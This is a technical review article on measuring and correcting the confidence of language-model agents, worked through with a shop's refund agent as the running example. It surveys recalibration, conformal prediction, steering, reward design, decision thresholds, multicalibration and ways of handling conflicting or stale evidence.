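An agent can give old observations less weight so that it never becomes too sure of them. *The Silent Scholar Problem* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) does this with a forgetting factor, γ, slightly below 1. As in subjective logic, the agent counts observations for and against a claim. At each step it multiplies both counts by γ, then adds 1 to the appropriate count if there is a new observation. The total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

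In the earlier example, carrier C had 98 past claims and an uncommitted share of 2%. With γ = 0.95, those claims would count as about 20. The uncommitted share would be 9% and would stay there however many more claims the shop investigated.

If no new observations arrive, both counts shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. Halving carrier C's counts lowers the probability that its next claim is genuine only from 80% to 79%, but doubles the uncommitted share to 4%. An agent that reports only the probability would therefore barely show that its evidence has aged.

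Forgetting makes an agent quicker to adapt but less accurate while nothing changes. Suppose a claim holds 80% of the time for 500 observations and 20% of the time after that. The table shows the typical error in the agent's estimate just before the switch and how many more observations it needs, on average, for the estimate to fall to 50%.

| Forgetting factor | Observations that still count | Typical error before the switch | Observations needed to reach 50% |
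|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 500 | 2 points | 500 |
| 0.999 | 394 | 2 points | 332 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 6 points | 14 |

Chong and colleagues simulated agents that track 100 claims, all of which switch from 80% to 20% after 500 steps. They compared an agent that chose claims to check at random with one that checked the claims it was least certain about, both with γ = 0.999. The second agent learned faster before the switch, but immediately afterwards it made larger errors and lagged behind the first for a time. The researchers attribute this to its greater confidence in the old answers, which meant it needed more evidence to overturn them. They suggest cutting the counts sharply after a very surprising observation, but didn't test this.

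These simulated agents are simple counters, so the result is only a hypothesis about language models. A language model has no explicit count of its evidence for a forgetting factor to reduce, so a developer who wanted to use one would have to keep the counts in separate software.

### Cases unlike those used for calibration

A change in the mix of cases can also make a confidence score unreliable, even if the model, the records and the rules stay the same. In the earlier example of 100 refund decisions marked 95%, the score was calibrated when one file in ten lacked a delivery record. Suppose the carrier's system starts breaking down often, and half of the files lack one. If the agent is still right on about 99% of files with the record and 60% of those without it, only about 79% of its decisions will be right, though it still marks every one 95%.

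According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse when new data differ from the original data, even if the model keeps some of its accuracy. The paper also cites later work in which larger models and training sets tended to improve both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar data.

Newer tests find similar problems in language models. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated scores on maths problems in one group of languages and tested them in another. Token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the paper's own method. A variant that also used token probabilities was well calibrated on data like those used to fit it, but did worse than the raw token probabilities when it was fitted on one collection of maths problems and tested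 on another.

*CALIBER* trained models to report confidence on maths problems, then tested them on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Its method had the lowest calibration error of those compared, but the models' stated confidence still didn't closely match their accuracy. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that a preference-trained version of Mistral-7B was clearly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, and that dividing its logits by a constant only partly corrected this.

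An adjustment that suits the original data can do harm on other data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) adjusted the scores of chest X-ray classifiers on one collection of images and applied the same adjustment to another. The classifiers became more confident in their wrong answers in all four comparisons. Methods that guarantee a maximum error rate also depend on new cases resembling the old ones, so a shop that starts selling furniture can't rely on a guarantee it obtained with clothing orders.

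## Can a model's confidence be corrected?

Developers may be able to fix poor confidence scores. The scores often err in a consistent direction, so a developer can measure the error and adjust for it. A model's hidden states can also contain information that its stated confidence lacks. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that, for Gemma 3 4B, a probe of hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.55 for stated confidence. Reasoning models are usually trained with rewards that don't depend on stated confidence, and developers can change those rewards.

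### Rescaling the scores

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, leaves the model unchanged and divides its logits by a constant, T, before the softmax. In the earlier parcel example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 gave Monday a probability of 84%. With T = 2, the logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and Monday's probability falls to 63%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of questions with known answers.

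The same method works on stated confidence if the developer first converts it to log-odds. Among the shop's twenty invented answers, 80% of those with a stated confidence of 95% were right, compared with 40% of those with a stated confidence of 25%. Maximum likelihood, the usual fitting method, gives a T of about 2.2 for these answers.

| Stated confidence | Log-odds | Divided by 2.2 | Corrected confidence | Share right |
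|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.34 | 79% | 80% |
| 25% | −1.10 | −0.50 | 38% | 40% |

The calibration error falls from 0.15 to about 0.015. The AUROC stays at 0.71, because the order of the scores doesn't change. Two refund decisions that had 95% confidence will both get 79%, even if only one of the files contains a delivery record.

Temperature scaling also can't move a score from one side of 50% to the other. If a model states 75% and is right 20% of the time, temperature scaling can at best lower the score towards 50%. Platt scaling solves this by multiplying the log-odds by one fitted constant and adding another.

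### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right answer. Suppose the shop wants sets that contain the correct delivery day at least 90% of the time:

1. It collects 99 past questions with known answers that nobody used to train the model.
2. For each question, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct day. A high result means that the model gave the correct day a low probability.
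3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th lowest as a cut-off. (With n past questions, this is number 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.) Suppose the cut-off is 0.90.
4. For a new parcel, it keeps every day for which 1 minus the probability is at most 0.90. If the model gives Monday 84%, Tuesday 11% and Wednesday 4%, the set contains Monday and Tuesday.

The guarantee assumes that the 99 old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's result is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct day. Ties can only raise that chance. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities, so it holds even for a poor model, though the sets will be larger.

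Like the calibrated 95% in the earlier example, the 90% is an average over all cases. Suppose a tenth of the shop's files lack a delivery record. If the sets contain the right answer for 94% of complete files and 54% of incomplete ones, the average is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%. To guarantee 90% for each group, the shop would have to calibrate complete and incomplete files separately.

Averaging can also hide a higher error rate when an agent uses the sets to decide when to act. The agent might approve or refuse a refund when the set contains one option, and hand the case over when it contains both. If 50 of 100 sets contain both options, those 50 can't be wrong, so all ten permitted errors could fall among the other 50. The agent would then be wrong in 20% of the decisions it made alone.

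Exchangeability fails when the data change. If half the files are later missing a record, the sets contain the right answer only 74% of the time, and the shop can't tell this from the calculation. A new refund policy also breaks exchangeability, because the right answers to the old cases followed the old policy.

### Steering confidence towards an internal estimate

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* instead tried to correct confidence inside the model. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on maths, general knowledge, trivia and common misconceptions. It sampled many answers to each question to measure how often the model was right, then trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from the hidden states before the model began to answer. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted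 the confidence the model stated when it only had to rate its chances of being right.

Each probe defines a direction in the space of hidden states along which its prediction rises. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes, it was below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this suggests that the two signals are almost unrelated rather than opposed.

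They seemed to oppose each other when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. A related comparison gave a cosine of −0.63 with that prompt, against +0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating. The researchers attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the wording of the prompt may be a better explanation. The prompt asked for the rating first, and the researchers took the hidden states before the model had written anything.

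The researchers used steering to correct the model's stated confidence, adding a fixed vector to its hidden states while it wrote. They built the vector by comparing the hidden states when the model stated high and low confidence about the same question. On maths problems, steering could move Llama's average stated confidence to anywhere between 18% and 86%. They then steered the model on each question until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate.

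| Maths problems (MATH) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These are large improvements, but the estimate comes entirely from the probe. Steering only makes the model write it down, and a developer with access to the hidden states could report the probe's figure directly. Because the probe runs before the model answers, it predicts how hard the question is for the model and can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. The test used ordinary maths problems, with no missing, contradictory or outdated records.

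### Components that inflate confidence

*Wired for Overconfidence* describes a search for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. The researchers took questions that a model had answered wrongly, replaced its answer with the correct one, and asked for its confidence again. In some cases the model's preference for high numbers fell sharply, and the researchers traced which components caused the drop. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, these were mainly a few in the middle and later layers. Eight of Qwen's top ten components on one set of questions were also in the top ten on the other two.

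A control experiment helps to explain why a correct answer can lower confidence. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect". The researchers replaced this in turn with the correct answer ("politician"), a plausible wrong one ("priest") and an absurd one ("board game"). Across many questions, all three kinds of replacement lowered the preference for high numbers by similar amounts. The components therefore seem to raise confidence in whatever the model answered, whether or not it is right.

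The researchers then steered the top ten components away from high confidence. The table shows ECE on two sets of factual questions (PopQA and NQOpen) and on MMLU. The rescaling results come from half of each data set, because the researchers used the other half to fit the constants.

| | Before | Best steering | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.302 | 0.008 |
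| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.245 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | not given | not given |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.304 | 0.016 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | not given | not given |

Platt scaling did better than steering in all four comparisons. The researchers present steering mainly as evidence that they found the right components, and don't claim it outperforms Platt scaling.

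The steered scores were still not very informative on NQOpen. Both models got only about a fifth of these questions right, so assigning 20% confidence to every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.16. At the strength with the lowest ECE, steering produced Brier scores of 0.159 for Qwen and 0.199 for Llama. It lowered average confidence to roughly the right level, but the scores were hardly better than a constant for Qwen and worse than one for Llama. These were again ordinary questions, without documents that could be missing or contradict one another.

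### Rewards that make accurate confidence pay

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. The Brier score has this property. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

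The last term doesn't depend on the reported confidence, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for reporting 60% and 0.36 for reporting 95%. Without the squares, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the average penalty would be 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

A model trained on the Brier score alone could avoid any penalty by giving answers that are certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding one point for a correct answer. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states that confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The paper shows that the logarithmic score, another proper rule, doesn't work because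 its penalty has no upper limit. With that score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average even with accurate confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would earn zero.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. For comparison, they trained a second version, rewarding only correct answers.

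| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike rescaling, this training improved discrimination, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward, since telling the comparison model to analyse its uncertainty only lowered its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar questions, however, the trained model's calibration error was still 0.21, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

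The training included examples with missing evidence, but the HotpotQA results in the table come from 1,000 questions with both key paragraphs present, so they don't show whether confidence falls when a paragraph is missing. *RL-ARC* (2026) also sets the reward to answer correctness minus the Brier score, and uses the model's stated confidence in both its reasoning and its answer.

### Why the training can fail

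The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may not produce it. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models start out stating almost only a few high confidence values. They prove that the reward pushes a model towards a value in proportion to how often the model already writes it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and writes either "95%" or "30%". The push towards "30%" is about 25 times stronger if the model writes it half the time than if it writes it 1% of the time.

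Training Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward reduced the calibration error, but AUROC did not rise during training. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final results, however, average AUROC on maths was 0.82 for the trained model and 0.72 for the original. The reward can therefore improve discrimination, though not by as much as might be possible.

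Their remedy is to train the model on example responses with a wide range of confidence values before using the reward. This reduced the calibration error from 0.145 to 0.086 on maths and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. AUROC rose to 0.86 on maths but only from 0.69 to 0.71 on general questions. The 16 test sets were standard benchmarks, and the researchers didn't add contradictory or outdated evidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trains a direct numerical output instead of having the model write its confidence as text. This had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods the paper compared on maths and code.

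The choice of training examples can also make the correction fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right. His preregistered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, which removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the experiment failed by the plan's criteria.

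Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions, while a control with shuffled confidence values stayed at chance (0.501). But accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the model almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 5%. It was right 77.1% of the time at 95% and 22.3% at 5%. Temperature scaling could correct this error, since dividing the log-odds by 2.4 would change the two scores to about 77% and 23%. This second experiment wasn't part of the registered plan and used one model, one training run and ordinary questions, so it needs repeating.

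### Training with contradictory passages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, did test their method on bad evidence. They gave two models a correct passage, then added two passages that supported a wrong answer. Average confidence stayed about the same, but calibration error rose and AUROC fell. Adding irrelevant passages made the models more confident.

They then wrote rules telling a model to ignore irrelevant passages, and to rely on what it learned in training if the passages contradict each other or none of them helps. They had each model answer questions with contradictory, irrelevant or missing evidence, and kept about 2,000 responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and followed the rules, and which had the best Brier scores. Training on these responses gave the following averages over four sets of questions with the same kinds of evidence.

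| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.266 | 0.605 | 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.264 | 0.730 | 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.311 | 0.657 | 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.344 | 0.654 | 0.723 |

Training on the same answers and confidence scores without the reasoning about passages helped much less, and made both DeepSeek models worse. So the models seem to benefit from learning to assess the evidence. But all four calibration errors remain above 0.25, a level the researchers call unsatisfactory. They also tested only small models and short factual questions.

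The rule for contradictions would sometimes mislead the refund agent. If an old copy of the policy allows 30 days and the current one allows 14, the agent should check the dates on the copies. Under the rule, it would instead rely on its training, where 30 days is more common.

The *NOVA* tests didn't include outdated passages as a separate category. In principle, a reward based on the Brier score could teach a model to discount old records if the training files showed each record's age and some records changed before the model acted. For a six-hour-old record that changes once a day on average, the best confidence to report would be 76%, as calculated earlier, whether or not the shop had just changed that record.

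## When should the state of the evidence overrule a high confidence score?

Even when a confidence score is accurate, an agent should also weigh what the shop gains from a right decision and loses from a wrong one.

### The threshold for acting

Suppose a right decision on a refund is worth 1 to the shop, a wrong one loses 9, and handing the case to a member of staff is worth 0. If the agent's decision has probability p of being right, acting on it is worth p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9 on average. This is above zero only when p is above 0.9, so the agent should act alone only when it is more than 90% sure. In general, if a right decision gains G and a wrong one loses L, the threshold is L/(G + L). If each handover instead costs the shop 0.5 in staff time, acting is better whenever 10p − 9 is above −0.5, so the threshold falls to 85%.

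A developer can put the threshold in the model's instructions or in separate software. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model both the penalty for a wrong answer and the threshold that follows from it.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested such instructions on 12 versions of four open models with three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. The threshold also made little difference when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was right.

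Other models may do better. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B took a stated threshold into account, but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that its training method teaches models to adapt to any target stated in the instructions.

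The alternative is a gate, a rule outside the model that decides whether the agent acts, checks further or hands over the decision. Moon tried one that let an answer through only if a recalibrated P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. A gate enforces the threshold reliably, but it can't make up for a bad score. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on a harder set, the gate with a 75% threshold did worse than never answering.

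### One score, two kinds of case

Suppose the shop reviews all the decisions its agent marked 95% confident. The sources agreed in 25 of every 27 decisions, and the agent was right in 97% of those cases. The sources conflicted in the other two, and the agent was right in 70% of those cases. The average is (25 × 97% + 2 × 70%) / 27 = 95%, so the score is exactly calibrated.

Suppose also that the agent can run a check, such as a call to the driver, that always shows whether its decision is right but lowers its payoff by 0.4. If the decision is right, the agent acts and gains 1, and otherwise it hands the case over. The expected payoff from checking is therefore p − 0.4.

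| | Sources agree | Sources conflict | All cases marked 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 97% | 70% | 95% |
| Act at once | 0.70 | −2.00 | 0.50 |
| Check first | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should act when the sources agree and check when they conflict, a policy that yields an average of 0.67 per case. An agent that knew only the confidence score would do best to check every case, for an average of 0.55. If it couldn't check, it would act on every case and average 0.50, losing 2.00 on each case where the sources conflict.

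With the check available, acting is better than checking only when p is above 1 − 0.4/9, or 95.6%, and checking is better than handing over only when p is above 40%. A score of 95% is above the original threshold of 90% but just below the 95.6% needed to act without checking.

As with the missing delivery records earlier, the score is calibrated overall, but the agent does much worse when the evidence conflicts. When the agent overrules the score because of a conflict, it is taking into account a fact that the score left out. If the score had already been 70% for the conflicting cases, the agent would have had no reason to overrule it.

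### Calibration within subgroups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) treats this problem as a question of fairness. A bank could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but the bank would turn away members who were very likely to repay.

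Their remedy, multicalibration, requires a score to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. Among the cases in a group that receive the same score, the average true probability must be within a small margin of that score. The shop's score fails this test for the group "sources conflict", where a score of 95% is 25 points too high.

To correct the scores, a developer finds a group in which a given score is far from the observed success rate, replaces the score with that rate for that group, and repeats until no large gap is left. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this correction need not increase the squared error of the predictions. In the refund example, a score of 95% would become 70% for files with a conflict and 97% for the rest. The Brier score for these cases would improve only from 0.0475 to 0.0425, but the value of the agent's decisions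 would rise from 0.55 to 0.67 per case. A developer who looked only at average accuracy might not think the correction worthwhile.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a real case much like the invented one. They calibrated confidence in Qwen3-8B's answers separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, which looks fine. They then separated the answers for which the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options. Those were right 50.0% of the time, and the other 53 were right 90.6% of the time. (The published rates imply that there were only 34 in the less accurate group.)

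Fedorova and colleagues formed such groups by having a language model answer yes/no questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Adding these groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. The study concerns doubts within the model's own reasoning, so it doesn't show that conflicting documents would form an equally useful group. They also prove that an extra group can help only if it carries information about errors that the existing groups miss, and even then it might not.

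The shop needs enough marked cases to correct its scores this way. To estimate the 70% to within about ten points, it would need around 80 decisions on conflicting files, which means nearly 1,100 decisions scored at 95%. It would need less data to find that these files fall below the 90% threshold. About 270 decisions would include 20 with a conflict. If six of those 20 were wrong, the agent would almost certainly be right less than 90% of the time on such files, since an agent with 90% accuracy would make six or more mistakes in only about one in 90 samples of that size.

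Somebody also has to identify the groups. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason industry has made little use of multicalibration. It also notes that multicalibration is hard to run on large data sets and may make other measures of performance worse. In the earlier example of the recalled product, the shop couldn't have corrected the score for recalled goods because nobody had told it to look for them.

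### Putting a price on each check

A shop that knows its agent's accuracy in each kind of case can let the agent work out which checks are worth making. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that can ask their users questions. The value of a question is how much its answer would improve the agent's decision on average, calculated as in the earlier example of investigating one more old claim. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, and stops when no question's value exceeds its cost.

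The driver's answer in the earlier example was always right. Suppose the agent can instead buy a doorstep photograph, also for 0.4, that points to the right decision 90% of the time. For a file with conflicting sources, the photograph will confirm a right decision with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and a wrong one with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. If the agent acts only after a confirmation, it gains 0.63 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.36 on average. Although conflict makes evidence more valuable, this gain is less than the photograph costs, so the agent should hand the case over without buying it.

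Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, this method adapts to the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a patient correctly earned 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the patient. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) instead penalizes checks by multiplying the final reward by a discount that depends on the steps taken to explore. Each check therefore reduces the reward by a larger amount when success is worth more, which suits decisions that lose value with delay.

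Calculating the value of each check is the best approach when the shop has good records of past decisions and several checks to choose from. Its weakness is that the agent's own probabilities determine the result. In Dong and colleagues' method, the model estimates how likely each possibility is and how each answer would change those estimates. A model with 97% confidence in a decision despite conflicting evidence will calculate that the driver's answer is worth 9 × 0.03 = 0.27, less than its price of 0.4, and won't call. The shop can avoid this by using measured success rates instead of the model's estimates.

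### Fixed vetoes

A veto stops the agent regardless of its confidence score. The shop might forbid its agent to decide a refund when the delivery record is missing, when two required records conflict, or when the agent last read the policy more than ten minutes ago.

A veto doesn't require an estimate of how often the agent is right in such cases, so the shop can introduce it before it has any data. Staff can check the log to confirm that the agent followed it. If separate software enforces the veto, the agent can't bypass it with a persuasive argument.

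Vetoes work best when a mistake does much more harm than a delay, especially if the mistake is irreversible. In the central example, handing over every conflicting file is worth 0.65 per case, almost as much as the 0.67 from checking those files.

Vetoes work badly when little is at stake. If a wrong refund lost only 1, the threshold for acting would be 50%. Acting on a conflicting file would be worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, which is more than the 0.30 from checking it, but the veto would still stop the agent. Vetoes also stop more decisions as the number of required records grows. If a decision needs ten records and each is independently missing or out of date in 3% of cases, a rule that requires all ten will stop 26% of decisions.

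### Choosing by the worst case

Sometimes an agent can't settle on one probability, but a veto seems too crude. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that reasonable people in this position don't act as if they had a single probability in mind. In his best-known example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below one third, and the second implies that it is above one third.

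Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, proposed a rule that allows both choices. The decision-maker keeps a set of possible probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under each, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In Ellsberg's urn, the lowest possible chance of winning is zero for black and one third for red. It is one third for "red or yellow" and two thirds for "black or yellow".

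Suppose the warehouse has just installed a new logging system, and its log contradicts the carrier's. The shop has no record of such conflicts, but believes the agent's accuracy on them is between 60% and 97%.

| | If accuracy is 60% | If accuracy is 97% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −3.00 | 0.70 | −3.00 |
| Check first | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent should check, but part of that conclusion holds without the rule. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes options that are at least as good under every probability in the set from options that are better only in the worst case. Checking beats handing over at any accuracy from 60% to 97%, so anyone who accepts that range should reject handing over. The agent needs the worst-case rule only to choose between checking and acting at once, because the better choice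 there depends on the accuracy.

The rule suits new situations where the shop can state a believable range but has no good reason to pick a number within it. Its drawback is that the least favourable figure decides the result, however unlikely that figure is, so much depends on who sets the range. If the shop allowed any accuracy from 0 to 100%, the worst case for checking would be −0.4, because every check might show that the agent was wrong. The agent would then hand over every file without checking, so uncertainty would lead it to turn down cheap evidence. The penalty method described earlier applies the same idea less strictly by giving distant probabilities less weight, but somebody still has to decide how steep the penalty should be.

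### Matching the response to the fault

None of these rules works well if the agent treats every doubt in the same way. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, makes this argument about the people who review AI decisions afterwards. If evidence is missing, they should try to recover it. If its meaning is disputed, they should review it, pass it on or record the disagreement. If the records no longer show which events belong to the same decision, they should block the action or narrow what the system may do. Tallam warns that a single category called "uncertainty" leads organisations to overreact to ordinary ambiguity or to treat unreadable records as just another low score. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, but a similar classification makes sense for an agent that hasn't acted yet:

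- If the delivery record is missing, the agent should fetch it. Thinking for longer about the customer's message can't replace it.
- If the two logs conflict, the agent should adjudicate. It should first make sure that both describe the same parcel, then look for a source that doesn't depend on either, such as the doorstep photograph.
- If the policy may have changed, the agent should read it again.
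- If the customer's request is unclear, the agent should ask her.
- If no affordable check could settle the matter, the agent should hand the case over and say what remains unresolved.

An agent that chooses the wrong response can miss an easy fix. In the earlier example, an agent that was 98% sure of a record should be only 76% sure six hours later if the record changes about once a day. Acting on it would then be worth about −1.40. Reopening the record restores the 98% and makes acting worth 0.80, minus a tiny amount for the lookup. Sending the file to a member of staff would be worth 0, and asking the model to reconsider its answer would achieve nothing. The agent should reopen the record last, because the policy information keeps ageing while the agent waits for the driver to call back.

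Even a perfect calculation of the value of information will never recommend a check that the agent's developers haven't provided, as Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) point out in *Before Agents Decide*. They divide useful checks into acquiring new evidence, transforming evidence the agent already has, and probing a system to see how it responds. In the refund case, an agent that can only search for documents can't convert both logs to the same time zone, a transformation that might show that the parcel went back to the depot before the successful delivery. It also can't issue a refund on a test account, a probe that would reveal that the "refund" button now gives store credit.

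### Counting the same doubt twice

If a conflict has already lowered a score, lowering it again for the same conflict is a mistake. Suppose the agent gives a group of files with conflicting evidence a score of 92% and is right on 92% of them. With no check available, acting on each file is worth 0.20. A rule that subtracted another 25 points for the conflict would reduce the score to 67%, and the agent would hand over all of these files.

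The shop can test for this by comparing files with the same score. If the agent is right equally often with and without a conflict, the conflict adds no information about errors beyond the score, and the shop should leave the score unchanged. The same condition appears in Opoku and Banahene's theorem about when a conflict score improves the prediction of errors.

The experiments described earlier suggest that confidence scores often already reflect part of the effect of conflicting evidence. When Han and colleagues placed an incorrect document after a correct one, average confidence fell by 4.8 points and accuracy by 9.1. A developer who subtracted the full 9.1 points from the lowered score would count about half of the drop in accuracy twice. The safest correction is to replace the score with the measured success rate for such cases, because the developer then doesn't need to work out how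 much of the effect the score already reflects.

Measured rates also account for cases where conflict doesn't mean more errors. In Opoku and Banahene's bank marketing data, the confident predictions with the most conflict were the most reliable. Measured rates would raise the scores of these predictions, whereas a veto would send them to staff and let the least reliable ones through.

### Conflicts with worthless sources

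A veto on conflicting evidence can cause delays for no benefit. Suppose the agent is right 97% of the time when it relies on the carrier's log, and the shop adds a second source that is no better than a coin toss. This source will contradict the agent's decision half the time, but the agent will still be right in 97% of those cases. If every contradiction triggers the veto, the shop loses 0.70 on half its cases. Anyone who can give the agent a document can also trigger the veto on purpose.

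The weight given to a contradiction should depend on how reliable its source is. Suppose the second source makes its errors independently and is right a fraction r of the time. When it contradicts a decision that has a 97% chance of being right, the odds fall from 97:3 to 97(1 − r):3r. They drop below 9:1, the odds for the 90% threshold, only if r is above about 78%. With the perfect check available for 0.4, the agent should stop and check if r is above about 60%. A source less reliable than that shouldn't change the agent's action. The shop could keep its veto but limit it to sources that have passed such a test, which would remove most of the pointless delays and keep the rule easy to enforce.

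### Should a self-critic always win?

The agent may also receive evidence about its own reasoning, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. The carrier's log is first-order evidence because it bears directly on whether the parcel arrived. A warning that the agent usually misreads these logs is higher-order evidence because it bears on the parcel's arrival only by casting doubt on the agent's reasoning.

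Suppose the warning comes from a reliable source, but the agent has read the log correctly this time. Philosophers disagree about what the agent should believe. On "defeat" views, the warning removes the agent's justification, so the agent should give up its conclusion. On the "right-reason" view, which Michael Titelbaum defends, the agent's reasoning was sound and it should reject the warning. On "level-splitting" views, the agent can reasonably believe both that the parcel arrived and that it isn't justified in believing so. Philosophers call this state epistemic akrasia, by analogy with acting against one's better judgement.

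Defenders of the defeat view object that an akratic agent could dismiss any criticism. It could argue that the parcel did arrive, so the warning must be misleading in this case, and it could say the same about every other warning.

In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) asks whether developers should build agents that always drop a conclusion when their own self-assessment rejects it. A good practical argument for this is that if warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better by obeying them all.

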